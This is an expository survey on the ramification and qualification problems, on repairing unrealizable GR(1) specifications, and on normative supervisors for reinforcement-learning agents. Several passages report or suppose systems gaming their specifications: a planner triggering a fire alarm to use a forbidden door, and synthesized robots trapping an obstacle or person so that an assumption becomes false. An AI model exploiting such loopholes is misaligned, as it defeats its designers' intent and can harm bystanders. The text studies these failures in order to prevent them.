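Anyone who has used a suitcase expects it to open. But a reasoner that looks for the smallest change can't choose between the last two rows, because each row changes two facts and neither set of changes contains the other. A similar tie caused the Yale shooting problem.

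In *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, McIlraith (1997) models a power plant. One law in the model is that water enters a pipe if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply work. McIlraith found that when somebody turns on the pump, three outcomes tie under minimal change: the water flows, the power supply fails, or the pump breaks.

The ties arise because a logical law supports inferences in several directions. The suitcase law implies that if both latches are up, the case is open. It also implies that if latch 1 is up and the case is closed, latch 2 is down. Someone looking at a closed suitcase can use the second inference, but raising latch 1 does not push latch 2 down.

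### Rules that work in one direction

Lin's solution was to state explicitly what causes what. In this formulation, having both latches up causes the case to be open, and there is no corresponding rule by which a latch drops.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replace domain laws with one-way rules. In their notation, the suitcase needs three:

- up1 and up2 ⇒ open
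- not up1 ⇒ not open
- not up2 ⇒ not open

To test a possible next state, one takes the facts it shares with the old state, adds the action's direct effects, and applies the rules. The state is acceptable if the result is exactly that state. If the case opens, the shared fact is that latch 2 is up. Adding the raised latch 1 and applying the first rule gives the open case, so the test succeeds. If latch 2 drops instead, the shared fact is that the case is closed. No rule has a conclusion about latches, so the rules cannot produce the drop, and the test fails.

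McCain and Turner prove that if ordinary laws replace the rules, the same test accepts exactly the outcomes that minimal change accepts, so the direction of the rules breaks the tie.

Thielscher's method applies causes one at a time. The designer supplies the law and a list of which facts can influence which others. In the suitcase example, each latch can influence whether the case is open. A procedure then generates causal relationships such as "raising latch 1 causes the case to open if latch 2 is up". After an action, the software makes the direct changes, then applies these relationships until the state fits every law. For the ten circuits, 40 relationships replace the 2,048 entries.

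This method also finds some outcomes that minimal change would miss. In one of Thielscher's circuits, closing a switch powers a bulb and also activates a relay, which opens a second switch and cuts the bulb off. The bulb may flash for an instant, and the flash may trigger a detector that then stays on. A reasoner that minimizes change would predict that the detector stays off, because that outcome involves fewer changes.

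Planning languages now include such rules. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, illustrates them with a version of the suitcase example. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) encodes Lin's original example for an answer set solver, which can check that the suitcase opens and plan how to open it when both latches are down.

### Protecting the suitcase

Suppose the suitcase is full of glasses and hangs from a hook, and the courier must raise latch 1 to free a label caught under it. The objective is F up1 and G not open. If the model contains only direct effects, the frame default implies that the closed case stays closed. The planner will therefore raise latch 1 at once and report a satisfaction probability of 1, and the glasses will fall out. The objective correctly requires the case to stay closed, but the planner cannot predict the violation because the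 model omits the indirect effect of raising the latch.

If the model includes the causal rules, the planner can have the robot lower latch 2 before it raises latch 1, and the case stays closed.

A stricter author might require that nothing except latch 1 change. The domain law allows four combinations of the three facts, one for each arrangement of the latches. This specification requires a combination that the law rules out, with latch 1 up, latch 2 still up and the case still closed, so no run can satisfy it. The phone contract that moved messages to the trash had the same problem, because a law forced a change that the author had not mentioned.

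Keeping a fact unchanged can also require action. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) points out that when both latches are up, closing the case is not enough to keep it closed, because the spring opens it again. Someone also has to move a latch or hold the case closed, and the only effect of holding it is to prevent a change.

Writing inertia clauses only for basic facts, such as the positions of the latches, and letting the facts that depend on them change freely does not reliably solve the problem. Some early approaches to the ramification problem divided facts this way to make predictions, but Thielscher shows that the division can fail even for that purpose. In the relay circuit, the relay controls the second switch, which in turn controls the bulb, so the switch belongs in both groups. The division suits objectives even less, because "open", the fact that matters for the glasses, is a dependent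 fact and would be left free to change.

Weld and Etzioni avoided the ramification problem by banning domain laws. They called the resulting need to list every effect "unpalatable", though standard in planning. For example, the description of moving block A off block B must state that B is now clear, even though this follows from what "clear" means. For the suitcase, whoever describes the actions would have to write that raising latch 1 opens the case if latch 2 is up. Their planner could then confront the threat by lowering latch 2 first. But if this conditional effect were left out, the planner would not detect the threat to the glasses.

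### The potato in the tailpipe

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action or every exception to a rule. John McCarthy's well-known example is a car that won't start because of a potato in its tailpipe. Few people would think to list "no potato in the tailpipe" as a precondition for driving to work, and anyone who did could easily think of another obstacle. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) calls specifying all the sufficient conditions for an action "an incredibly hard task".

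Software can derive some preconditions automatically from domain laws. Thielscher's example is the law that only living turkeys walk. If a hunter shoots a walking turkey, it stops walking, which is an indirect effect. But the hunter can't entice a dead turkey to walk, because death causes a turkey to stop walking, while walking doesn't cause it to be alive. The software therefore derives the precondition that the turkey must be alive.

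Sometimes the person writing a specification has to decide whether a law produces indirect effects or only restricts actions. In an example from McCain and Turner, an emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow, and the second block already is. If the decree produces indirect effects, painting the first block yellow makes the second one lose its color. If it only restricts actions, nobody can paint the first block yellow. The formula, "not both yellow", is the same in both cases.

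Treating a rule as a physical mechanism is another way to put a requirement in the model instead of the objective. For example, if an office tells its staff never to have both loading bay doors open at once, a planner that makes this mistake will wrongly predict that opening one door closes the other.

Neither method can produce the precondition about the potato unless the model contains some law connecting tailpipes with engines.

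### Never open the fire door

Rules about what an agent may do have the same difficulty as preconditions. An author who wants the courier to leave the fire door alone might write G not fire_door_open. This works on an ordinary day, but the author would probably want exceptions for a fire, a drill, or a person trapped behind the door:

G(fire_door_open → (fire or drill or trapped)).

These exceptions can have exceptions too. During a fire, the robot should keep the door closed if the fire is on the other side, unless somebody is trapped there. During a drill, it should keep the door closed if the drill covers only another wing. If each of the three exceptions has two exceptions of its own, and each of those has two more, the author has 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 conditions to write, and there may be further levels. The formula also only *permits* the robot to open the door, so a separate clause is needed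 if the robot should open it for a trapped person.

An unstated constraint leaves a formula too loose, as with the vase, while an unstated exception makes it too strict. A formula that is too strict rules out some traces the author would want, such as the one in which the robot frees a trapped person. A single formula can have both faults. For example, F delivered and G not fire_door_open allows the robot to break a vase and forbids it to open the fire door even during a fire.

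Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that followed an overly strict rule. The cars were programmed not to run into obstacles, so they stopped in front of seagulls standing in the street. A human driver would edge forward until the birds moved, and the developers later added this knowledge to the system.

The seagulls made the missing exception obvious. But in the fire door example, the rule could seem correct for years because fires are rare, and a test of ordinary deliveries would not reveal the fault.

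Adding an exception to an overly strict rule can also make it too loose. Suppose the courier's ramp route takes 30 minutes, the route through the fire door takes 20, and "fire" becomes true whenever the alarm rings. Once the author adds the exception for fires, a planner that minimizes delivery time may have the robot spend a minute setting off the alarm and then use the door. This plan satisfies the formula and takes nine minutes less than the ramp route.

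### Whether the lists can ever be complete

In a closed system, an author can list all the exceptions. The suitcase example has three facts and one law, so an author can check every possible state. The courier example has 20 propositions, which allow about a million combinations. An author could in theory decide for each one whether the fire door may be open. That would cover every exception that depends on the current state and that this vocabulary can express, but making a million decisions is impractical.

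Researchers have therefore solved one part of the ramification problem. Given the right causal laws, software can derive long chains of indirect effects, but it cannot supply the laws themselves. Thielscher acknowledges in a footnote that nobody can expect to derive an indirect effect if the model includes no knowledge suggesting that it might exist. Similarly, logics that handle exceptions, which a later section covers, can apply the exceptions they are given but not one that nobody mentioned, such as a seagull.

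Some gaps in a model become apparent only after people start using the system. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product reached Asia. They count the ramification and qualification problems among the "practical challenges" of building a model. The evidence supports that description better than it supports a claim that complete models are impossible.

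Incomplete laws can still be useful. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, notes that axioms stating that nothing else changes are not strictly true in real settings but are good approximations. Juba works with rules that hold with some probability in cases drawn from a fixed distribution. If a conclusion follows logically from k rules, and rule i fails with probability εᵢ, then the conclusion holds with probability at least

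1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

Suppose a courier's plan depends on 500 assumptions, each that some fact stays unchanged. If each assumption fails once in 10,000 cases, the plan's predicted result holds at least 95% of the time, but if each fails once in 1,000, the guarantee drops to 50%. These are the best guarantees possible without more information about the distribution.

This result is encouraging for routine work, but it depends on the plan facing the same kinds of cases in which the failure rates were measured. An optimizer may choose a plan that people would almost never carry out, and the assumptions may fail much more often under such a plan. For example, someone who measured how often suitcases stay closed during ordinary deliveries, when nobody touches the latches, would learn little about what happens when a robot raises a latch.

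### Learning what the model left out

Another option is to let the agent learn about side effects after deployment. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, studied agents whose models covered everything needed for the task but not the damage that doing it could cause.

In their first test, an agent pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid as quickly as possible. Pushing it over one type of surface carries a hidden penalty of 10, and over another type a penalty of 5. In the second test, a car drives across a grid with puddles. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, but driving fast through a puddle carries a hidden penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. The researchers used five versions of each test and averaged the results over 100 trials.

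The agent collects feedback about penalties, trains a statistical model to predict them in new situations, and plans again. The task still has priority, so the new plan may be worse than the best plan for the task by only a limited amount, called the slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects, the algorithm computes the best plan, computes it again with every harmful action forbidden, and takes the difference. For a courier with a 10-step corridor past the vase and a 14-step detour, the slack would be 4. If no plan remains without the harmful actions, the side effects are unavoidable.

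The type of feedback made a difference:

| Feedback | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|
| A person corrects the agent's actions as it works | Needed few samples, but requires constant supervision |
| The agent asks for the exact penalty of random actions | Large reduction in penalties with 500 samples |
| A person rejects every harmful action among random ones | Large reduction in penalties with 500 samples |
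| A person demonstrates the task | Better than no feedback, but more demonstrations did not always remove the side effects |

Demonstrations gave the agent no information about places the person never visited. The agent could also learn by exploring a simulator, but a designer then had to put the penalties into it.

The agent learned much less well when its description of the world left out the relevant feature. In one version of the box test, the agent's data recorded whether it was pushing the box but not what surface it was on. The same action then only sometimes brought a penalty, and the agent had no way to tell the cases apart. The car had the same difficulty when its data included its speed but not puddles or pedestrians.

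In the researchers' other approach, a person watches sample runs and changes the environment, for example by moving a vase or covering the rug with a protective sheet, so the agent does not need to know about the rug. In a box test with 24 possible changes, five sample runs were enough to find a change that prevented the side effects without making the task take longer. In a driving test with potholes, ten runs were enough, provided that the route could score up to 25% worse and the person could consider every available change. Considering only four changes reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

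Both approaches need a person or a simulator to recognize the harm. The feedback method also assumes that a particular action in a particular state always causes the harm immediately, and that the harm is not dangerous enough to justify stopping the system. A splash from a puddle fits these assumptions, but a fire door left open may not.

In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues extend the feedback method to harms that depend on a whole run. A passenger might tolerate an occasional splash but object if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the trip. People or other sources label past runs by severity, and the agent learns a small automaton from them, which it uses to plan less harmful runs. This worked better than the earlier method in two test environments. The designer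 must still supply the propositions that the automaton reads, including one for puddles.

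## Weakening a specification that cannot be met

Inertia clauses and rules without exceptions can produce a specification that no controller can satisfy. Someone then has to relax it, and the relaxed version allows behavior that the original ruled out.

### A game against the environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formula. It treats the problem as a game that never ends. At each step, the environment sets the variables it controls, such as people's requests, and the controller responds by setting its own. The controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Otherwise, the environment has a counterstrategy that defeats every controller. The game has no probabilities, so even an unlikely sequence of events can make a specification unrealizable.

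A standard example is an arbiter, a controller that shares a communication bus on a chip between two devices called masters. The environment controls the requests r1 and r2 and the signal a, which is true when the bus is available and false when it is locked. The controller sets the grants g1 and g2.

| Clause | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | G(r1 → F g1) | Master 1 eventually gets what it requests |
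| Response 2 | G(r2 → F g2) | So does master 2 |
| Lock | G(not a → (not g1 and not g2)) | No grants while the bus is locked |
| Exclusion | G(not g1 or not g2) | Never both grants at once |

The specification is unrealizable, even though many traces satisfy all four clauses, including any in which the bus stays available and the masters take turns. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives the counterstrategy. The environment sends one request and then keeps the bus locked forever, so the controller must either ignore the request or break Lock.

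Authors exclude such environments by writing assumptions. The most common format is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", in which a specification has the form

assumptions → guarantees.

Each side can contain conditions on the first state, safety conditions that relate one step to the next, and liveness conditions of the form GF p, meaning that p holds infinitely often. The controller has to meet the guarantees only on runs where the assumptions hold, but it must not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. These restrictions make synthesis practical because the computation for GR(1) grows polynomially with the number of states in the game, while for unrestricted LTL it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. With the assumption G a, that the bus is never locked, the arbiter's four guarantees are realizable.

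### Finding the clauses that conflict

An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together, but removing any one makes the rest realizable. Without the assumption G a, the arbiter has two cores. One contains Response 1 and Lock, and the other contains Response 2 and Lock.

A repair has to break both cores. Deleting Lock is enough, but keeping it means deleting both response clauses. A method that deletes as few clauses as possible will therefore delete Lock, the only clause about locked buses. The same could easily happen to other protective clauses, because a clause that restricts many tasks can conflict with each of them and so appear in many cores.

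Authors can also weaken a guarantee without deleting it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing Response 1 with

G(r1 → ((not a or g2) W g1)),

where W is a "weak until" that does not require g1 ever to become true. Master 1 may now have to wait as long as the bus is locked or master 2 has it. With the matching change to Response 2, the specification is realizable and Lock survives. However, the new clauses allow an arbiter that gives master 2 the bus whenever it is available, so that master 1 waits forever. The original clauses ruled this out.

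The other kind of repair adds an assumption and leaves the guarantees unchanged. For the arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah propose the assumption GF a, which means that the bus always becomes available again. The controller can then wait for any lock to end.

### Granting access to a locked bus

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies specifications that fail after deployment. In its arbiter example, the specification assumes G a (a always holds), but then somebody locks the bus. This makes the assumption false, so the specification no longer requires anything of the controller. A repair must accept the observed run, must not strengthen any assumption or guarantee, and must be realizable.

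An earlier repair method, from 2023, replaced both G a and Lock with "true". While the bus is locked, the original specification allows only one of the four combinations of g1 and g2, the one with no grants. After the repair, Exclusion still forbids granting both, but the other three combinations are allowed, so the controller may grant access to a locked bus. If a lock lasts forever while master 1 is waiting, the controller must do so, because Response 1 still applies and makes no exception for locks.

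Georgescu and colleagues prefer repairs that keep all four guarantees and weaken only the assumption. One candidate is G((g1 or g2) → a), under which the environment may lock the bus only when neither master has a grant. Another is GF a. The earlier method missed G((g1 or g2) → a) because it stopped at the first workable repair, and it missed GF a because its search did not include changing "always" to "again and again".

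Their own method can weaken a clause by adding a condition to the "if" part, adding an alternative to the "then" part, or replacing an immediate requirement with an eventual one. It starts with the assumptions that the observed run violated. If weakening those assumptions cannot make the specification realizable, the method takes example runs from the environment's counterstrategy, weakens the guarantees enough to allow them, and checks again.

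They compared this with deleting whole clauses in five case studies:

| Case study | Unexpected event | Guarantee lost by deleting clauses | Specifications examined by their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Somebody locks the bus | Lock | 831 |
| Lift | All three call buttons are on at once | None | 21 |
| Mine pump | High water and methane occur together | Either "pump when water is high" or "no pumping in methane" | 4,571 |
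| Traffic light, one road | A car stays put at a green light | The road is clear again and again | 12 |
| Traffic light, two roads | Waiting cars disappear at a red light | None | 21 |

The method found one final repair in each of the five cases. All five repairs ranked above those made by deletion, and the reported comparison shows no loss of guarantees. This is encouraging, but the specifications are small, with at most seven variables, and the ranking is the researchers' own. The search is also too slow to use while a system is running, so the researchers suggest preparing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee.

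### Winning by making an assumption false

A specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees" is true whenever an assumption is false. If the controller can make an assumption false, it can satisfy the specification without meeting the guarantees.

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that has to patrol between two rooms. The specification assumes that the door between them opens again and again, and that it never opens while the robot is standing near it on the inside. Each assumption is reasonable, but if the robot stands inside the closed door forever, the door cannot satisfy both, so the specification never requires the robot to patrol.

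In their second example, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which could be a person. When the two are next to each other, neither may move toward the other. Because they can block each other's way, the author assumes that the obstacle eventually moves aside. In the controller that a synthesis tool produced, the robot often goes to the corner where the obstacle is standing and traps it there instead of heading for its goal. The obstacle can then never move aside, so the assumption is false and the robot can stay where it is.

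A specification author could fix the door example by allowing the door to stay closed while the robot is in the way. Ehlers and colleagues advise against adding such exceptions one at a time, for much the same reason that the patch cycle is unreliable. There can be many exploitable cases, they are hard to find, and having to find them all would defeat the purpose of automatic synthesis. Removing the assumptions would not work either, because the door might then never open and the robot could not patrol through it.

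A repair can keep Lock in the specification and still lead to the same behavior as deleting it. Suppose the repair adds the assumption G((g1 or g2) → a), master 1 makes a request, and the bus then stays locked. As long as the controller gives no grants, the assumption holds and the request goes unanswered, which violates Response 1. The controller can win only by granting access to the locked bus, because this makes the assumption false.

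The mine pump has a similar problem. The comparison by Georgescu and colleagues lists its guarantees as fully preserved, but the repaired specification in their appendix contains these clauses:

- Guarantee: after high water, the pump is on at the next step.
- Guarantee: after methane, the pump is off at the next step, unless methane and high water are both present at that step.
- Assumption: methane and high water never occur together while the pump is on.

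The new "unless" part makes no difference while the assumption holds, because the assumption rules out running the pump in that situation. But suppose that methane and high water appear together just after the start, with the pump still off. If the controller leaves it off, the pump must be on at the next step because of the high water. The environment can then clear the methane, and the second guarantee then requires the pump to be off. To win, the controller has to turn on the pump immediately, while methane is present. That makes the assumption false and cancels every later requirement, including the one to turn the pump off.

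A person would probably have chosen the simpler repair of turning on the pump when water is high *and there is no methane*, which the paper gives as an illustration. This openly weakens a guarantee and keeps the ban on pumping when methane is present.

### Controllers that leave the assumptions achievable

Ehlers and colleagues changed the synthesis algorithm instead of the specification. Their cooperative controllers must still meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. They must also leave the environment, at every point in a run, some way to continue that satisfies all the assumptions, so the robot may block the obstacle temporarily but may not trap it permanently.

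The algorithm prevents the controller from making any move that would leave the environment with no legal next move, and from waiting in positions from which the environment could never fulfill one of its liveness assumptions. As it runs, the controller moves toward each of its own goals and the environment's goals in turn when it can.

| Workspace | Standard synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|
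| 15-by-8 grid | 0.8 s | 1.3 s |
| 32-by-32 maze with a door | 27.7 s | 464.1 s |

The larger problem took about 17 times as long, although the worst-case complexity is the same. Some specifications have no cooperative controller, for instance because the environment can get itself stuck whatever the controller does. For these, the researchers suggest using an ordinary controller and switching to a cooperative one if the run reaches a state that allows it.

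Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, developed a similar algorithm and measured how often the standard one exploits the loophole. In their mazes, a robot and a moving obstacle must each keep visiting certain cells, and both must use a narrow passage. In all five mazes, the standard algorithm produced a robot that blocked the obstacle. In the smallest, the robot can park on a cell that the obstacle needs to visit.

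Blocking controllers were also smaller and faster to compute. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a controller with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds to find one with 5,799. When the researchers let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard algorithm's controller for that maze grew to 3,926 states. The standard algorithm had seemed more efficient mostly because its controllers blocked the obstacle instead of doing the task.

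These methods guarantee only that the environment has *some* way to satisfy its assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the obstacle may be unable to use that way. For example, the obstacle may have to go back and recharge its battery before it can reach its next cell, and the robot may be blocking its path because the specification doesn't include batteries. The methods also protect only what the author's assumptions cover. The person in the corner is safe from being trapped because the author assumed that they move, but a vase in the same corner is not protected.

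Cooperative synthesis could also test repairs. It would not let the arbiter break the assumption G((g1 or g2) → a) by granting access to a locked bus. Without that move, no controller can win, so the tool would reject the repair. It would reject the appendix version of the mine pump for the same reason. The arbiter with GF a would pass, because the controller cannot stop the environment from unlocking the bus.

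### Ranking the repairs

A tool that finds hundreds of repairs needs a way to choose among them. Georgescu and colleagues compare repairs by logical weakness. One formula is weaker than another if it accepts every trace the other accepts and at least one more. They prefer the repair with stronger guarantees and, if the guarantees are equivalent, the one with stronger assumptions.

The preference for strong assumptions is unusual, since most earlier work prefers weak ones, which let the controller work in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single surprise reveals little about how the environment behaves. A tool that weakens an assumption too far in one direction may have to weaken it in another after the next surprise, and the two changes together may force it to give up a guarantee.

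The arbiter shows the drawback of this preference. The final repair combines GF a with the assumption that nobody locks the bus while a master is requesting or using it. The first lock during a request makes the second assumption false, and the controller is again free to do anything until somebody repairs the specification. With GF a alone, all the guarantees would have remained in force.

Comparing specifications by logical weakness often doesn't determine which one to choose. Once methane and high water can occur together, the mine pump's specification can be weakened by deleting either the methane clause, which risks an explosion, or the water clause, which risks a flood. Each resulting specification accepts traces that the other rejects, so neither is weaker. Georgescu and colleagues say that the methane clause is clearly the one to keep, but that this judgment depends on knowledge the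 formulas do not contain, so their method leaves such choices to a person.

Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, compare repairs with numbers. Their tool, AuRUS, makes random changes to the assumptions and guarantees, combines parts of different candidates, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The score depends on whether a candidate is realizable, how much of its text matches the original, and how many traces the two have in common. If N(S) is the number of traces of a given length that satisfy S, the last part is

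½ × [N(S and S′)/N(S) + N(S and S′)/N(S′)],

where S is the original and S′ the candidate. Identical specifications score 1, and specifications with no traces in common score 0.

Exact counting is slow, so AuRUS approximates the count by counting paths through an automaton. For ten sets of 50 formulas, exact counts for 10-step traces took at least an hour per set, while the approximation took two seconds. The approximation ranked the formulas in the same order as the exact counts in nine sets and misplaced two formulas in the tenth.

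Brizzio and colleagues ran AuRUS ten times on each of 26 unrealizable specifications, and it found repairs in every run. On average it found 23 times as many repairs as random changes did, though random changes found more in three cases. For an arbiter without the Exclusion clause, it found an average of 467 repairs. They expect an expert to review the candidate repairs and check, for example, whether an added assumption is reasonable.

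One fix discussed for the arbiter turns Lock into Exclusion, and AuRUS can make this change in two small edits. Replacing "a" with "false" turns "no grants while the bus is locked" into "no grants ever", and changing "and" to "or" then gives "never both grants". The result looks much like the original clause, but it no longer refers to the lock.

Other methods count changes or violations. Minimal revision makes the specification realizable with the fewest changes, such as the fewest deleted clauses. Minimum-violation planning keeps the specification and selects the behavior that violates it least. Suppose a courier robot must violate one of two rules on every 20-step delivery. It can hold the fire door open for five steps, or it can break the vase at step 18. If the planner counts violated rules, the two plans tie. If it counts the steps during which a rule is violated, the total is five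 for holding the door and three for breaking the vase (steps 18 to 20), so the robot breaks the vase.

### Whether closeness tracks what matters

Like a count of changed facts, these measures do not reflect how bad the newly permitted behavior is. In the mine pump example, high water, methane and pumping can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations at each step. The two clauses "pump when water is high" and "no pumping in methane" together allow four of them. Deleting either clause raises the number to six, so a trace count based on these guarantees places both weakened specifications equally close to the original, although one permits a flood and the other an explosion.

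Counting can also lead to deleting the more important clause. Suppose one clause forbids the courier from blocking the fire door during an alarm while someone is on the stairs, and another requires it to keep its status light on. The first excludes one in eight combinations of its three facts, and the second excludes half the values of one fact. Over a single step, deleting the fire door clause gives a similarity of about 0.94 and deleting the status light clause gives 0.75, so the measure ranks deleting the fire door clause higher. Deleting a safety rule for rare emergencies will often give a high similarity, because such rules exclude few combinations.

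The measures still help narrow the choice. A repair that keeps every guarantee and needs only a believable assumption is better than one that deletes guarantees needlessly, and comparing them by logical weakness correctly identifies the better one. When two repairs each sacrifice something, someone who knows what the clauses are for has to choose between them.

### Reviewing a repair

Kress-Gazit and Torfah explain that synthesis tools report when a specification is unrealizable, but when one is too loose, they return a controller without indicating how they filled in what the author left open. A repair that loosens the specification too much therefore removes the warning and leaves an error that the tool can't detect.

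A reviewer who compares each clause with its replacement would notice that Lock had become "true". The change would be harder to miss if the tool also listed the behavior that the repair newly allows, here a grant to either master on a locked bus. For AuRUS's two-step edit, such a list would be more informative than the change in wording.

Reviewing only the guarantees would miss loopholes in the assumptions. A reviewer can start by checking whether each assumption refers to a variable the controller sets. G((g1 or g2) → a) refers to the grants, and the mine pump's new assumption refers to the pump, so the reviewer should ask whether the controller could make them false. GF a refers only to the lock, so it passes. Some assumptions have to refer to the controller's variables, as when a door's behavior depends on where the robot is, so this check can identify suspicious assumptions but cannot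 show whether they are harmful.

Neither check would reveal what a deleted clause was protecting by accident. Suppose the courier robot has a rule against entering the archive, which the author wrote to keep the files private. The rule also keeps the robot away from a shelf that it would knock over. If an addressee moves into the archive and a repair deletes the rule, a reviewer may decide that privacy is no longer a concern and approve the change. The specification never had a clause about the shelf, so the shelf would not appear in the list of changes.

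## Rules with exceptions as a source of unstated norms

Unlike the robot, a human courier would probably walk around the shelf in the archive without being told to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain the difference by comparing specifications with contracts. They imagine hiring a person to move the boxes in Amodei and colleagues' example, where a vase stands in the way. The contract pays for each box and does not mention vases, but the person goes around the vase anyway.

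Contracts are usually incomplete, for reasons that also apply to specifications. Drafters can't think of every contingency, and covering more of them takes effort. A court may also be unable to verify some conditions, much as a designer may be unable to make a robot recognize them. Law and custom fill the gaps with implied terms. A worker who breaks a vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and may feel ashamed.

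A robot has no such background unless someone provides it, for example as a norm base, which is a standing body of norms kept beside the task formula. The formula F delivered then specifies the task, and the norm base covers the vase and the fire door for every task. A norm written for all tasks will be wrong in some situations, so the norm base needs a logic that can handle exceptions and conflicts.

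### Defaults, defeaters and priorities

Reiter's default logic, the source of the frame default, offers one form for such norms. A default rule has a prerequisite, a consistency check and a conclusion:

at_door : ¬fire / keep_closed.

If the robot is at the fire door and its knowledge is consistent with there being no fire, it may conclude that it should keep the door closed. The frame default has the same form.

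In the fire door rule, the exception is part of the check, so an author who thinks of another exception has to edit the rule. Defeasible deontic logic puts exceptions in separate rules. It writes Op for "p is obligatory" and O¬p for "p is forbidden", and has four main ingredients:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it.
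- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establishes one. Authors use it to write a permission that overrides a prohibition.
- A priority (>) determines which of two conflicting rules wins.

The logic also distinguishes regulative norms, which make things obligatory, forbidden or permitted, from constitutive norms, under which one thing counts as another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. An automated car needs a constitutive norm that turning right counts as proceeding, or it cannot tell that the permission to turn right is an exception to the ban on proceeding. It may also need a constitutive norm that moving within a meter of an object counts as unsafe.

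For the courier, four rules are enough to show how a derivation works:

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| closed | ⇒ O¬open | The robot must not open the fire door |
| exit | fire ⇝ O open | A fire lifts that prohibition |
| smoke | smoke → fire | Smoke counts as fire |
| push | at_door, O¬open ⇒ O¬push | At the door, pushing the bar counts as opening it |

To prove an obligation, the logic needs a strict or defeasible rule that concludes it and whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite must then either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule whose conditions hold. Suppose the robot is at the door and there is no smoke:

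1. "Closed" has no conditions, so it supports O¬open.
2. Only "exit" opposes it, but "fire" does not follow from the facts, so "exit" drops out.
3. O¬open therefore holds.
4. Both conditions of "push" now hold and nothing opposes it, so the robot must not push the bar.

If there is smoke, "fire" follows and the rule "exit" applies. No rule for O¬open ranks above "exit", so the prohibition on opening fails, and so does the ban on pushing the bar that depends on it. If "closed" were a strict rule, the prohibition would hold even in a fire.

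An author can add "fire_behind ⇒ O¬open", ranked above "exit", to keep the door closed when the fire is on the other side. Another rule, "trapped ⇒ O open", ranked above both prohibitions, would make the robot open the door for a trapped person. The old rules stay unchanged, whereas the LTL version needs rewriting for each exception. But someone still has to think of each exception, so the logic does not solve the qualification problem.

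### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues placed this logic between an agent's learned policy and its actions. Their agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man, where it eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts that kill it on contact. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts are temporarily "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm base forbids eating ghosts, while the "vegetarian" one applies this ban only to the blue ghost.

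Before each move, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the state of the game into facts, such as where the ghosts are and whether they are scared.
2. It adds the constitutive norms for those positions. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden or obligatory.
4. The supervisor removes the moves that break a norm, and the agent picks the remaining one with the highest expected score.
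5. If no move remains, the supervisor assumes each possible move in turn to be obligatory, and counts the rules that then apply minus the rules that are defeated. The agent chooses among the moves with the highest count.

Pac-Man can't predict where a ghost will go, so the supervisor treats any move that could lead to eating one as a violation. It also records the game state whenever no compliant move exists.

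Because of the fifth step, the agent still gets a recommendation when it cannot comply. However, counting violations gives minor and serious ones equal weight, as counting changed facts does.

### Pac-Man in 1,000 games

In the first test, vegan Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 100 games, even though its policy had learned to eat them for points. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained this kind of policy for longer and ran 1,000 games with each norm base, and vegan Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts.

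| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, cautious | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | 0% | −175.0 | 0 / 0 |

The vegan norms removed almost all of the ghost-eating and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The average score fell because the highest possible score without eating ghosts is 1,370 instead of 2,170. The supervisor was also fast, with SPINdle taking about a millisecond on average, though it rarely had more than 50 rules to process.

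Nearly all the violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only one other situation, a dead end with a scared ghost at its entrance, leaves vegan Pac-Man without a compliant move.

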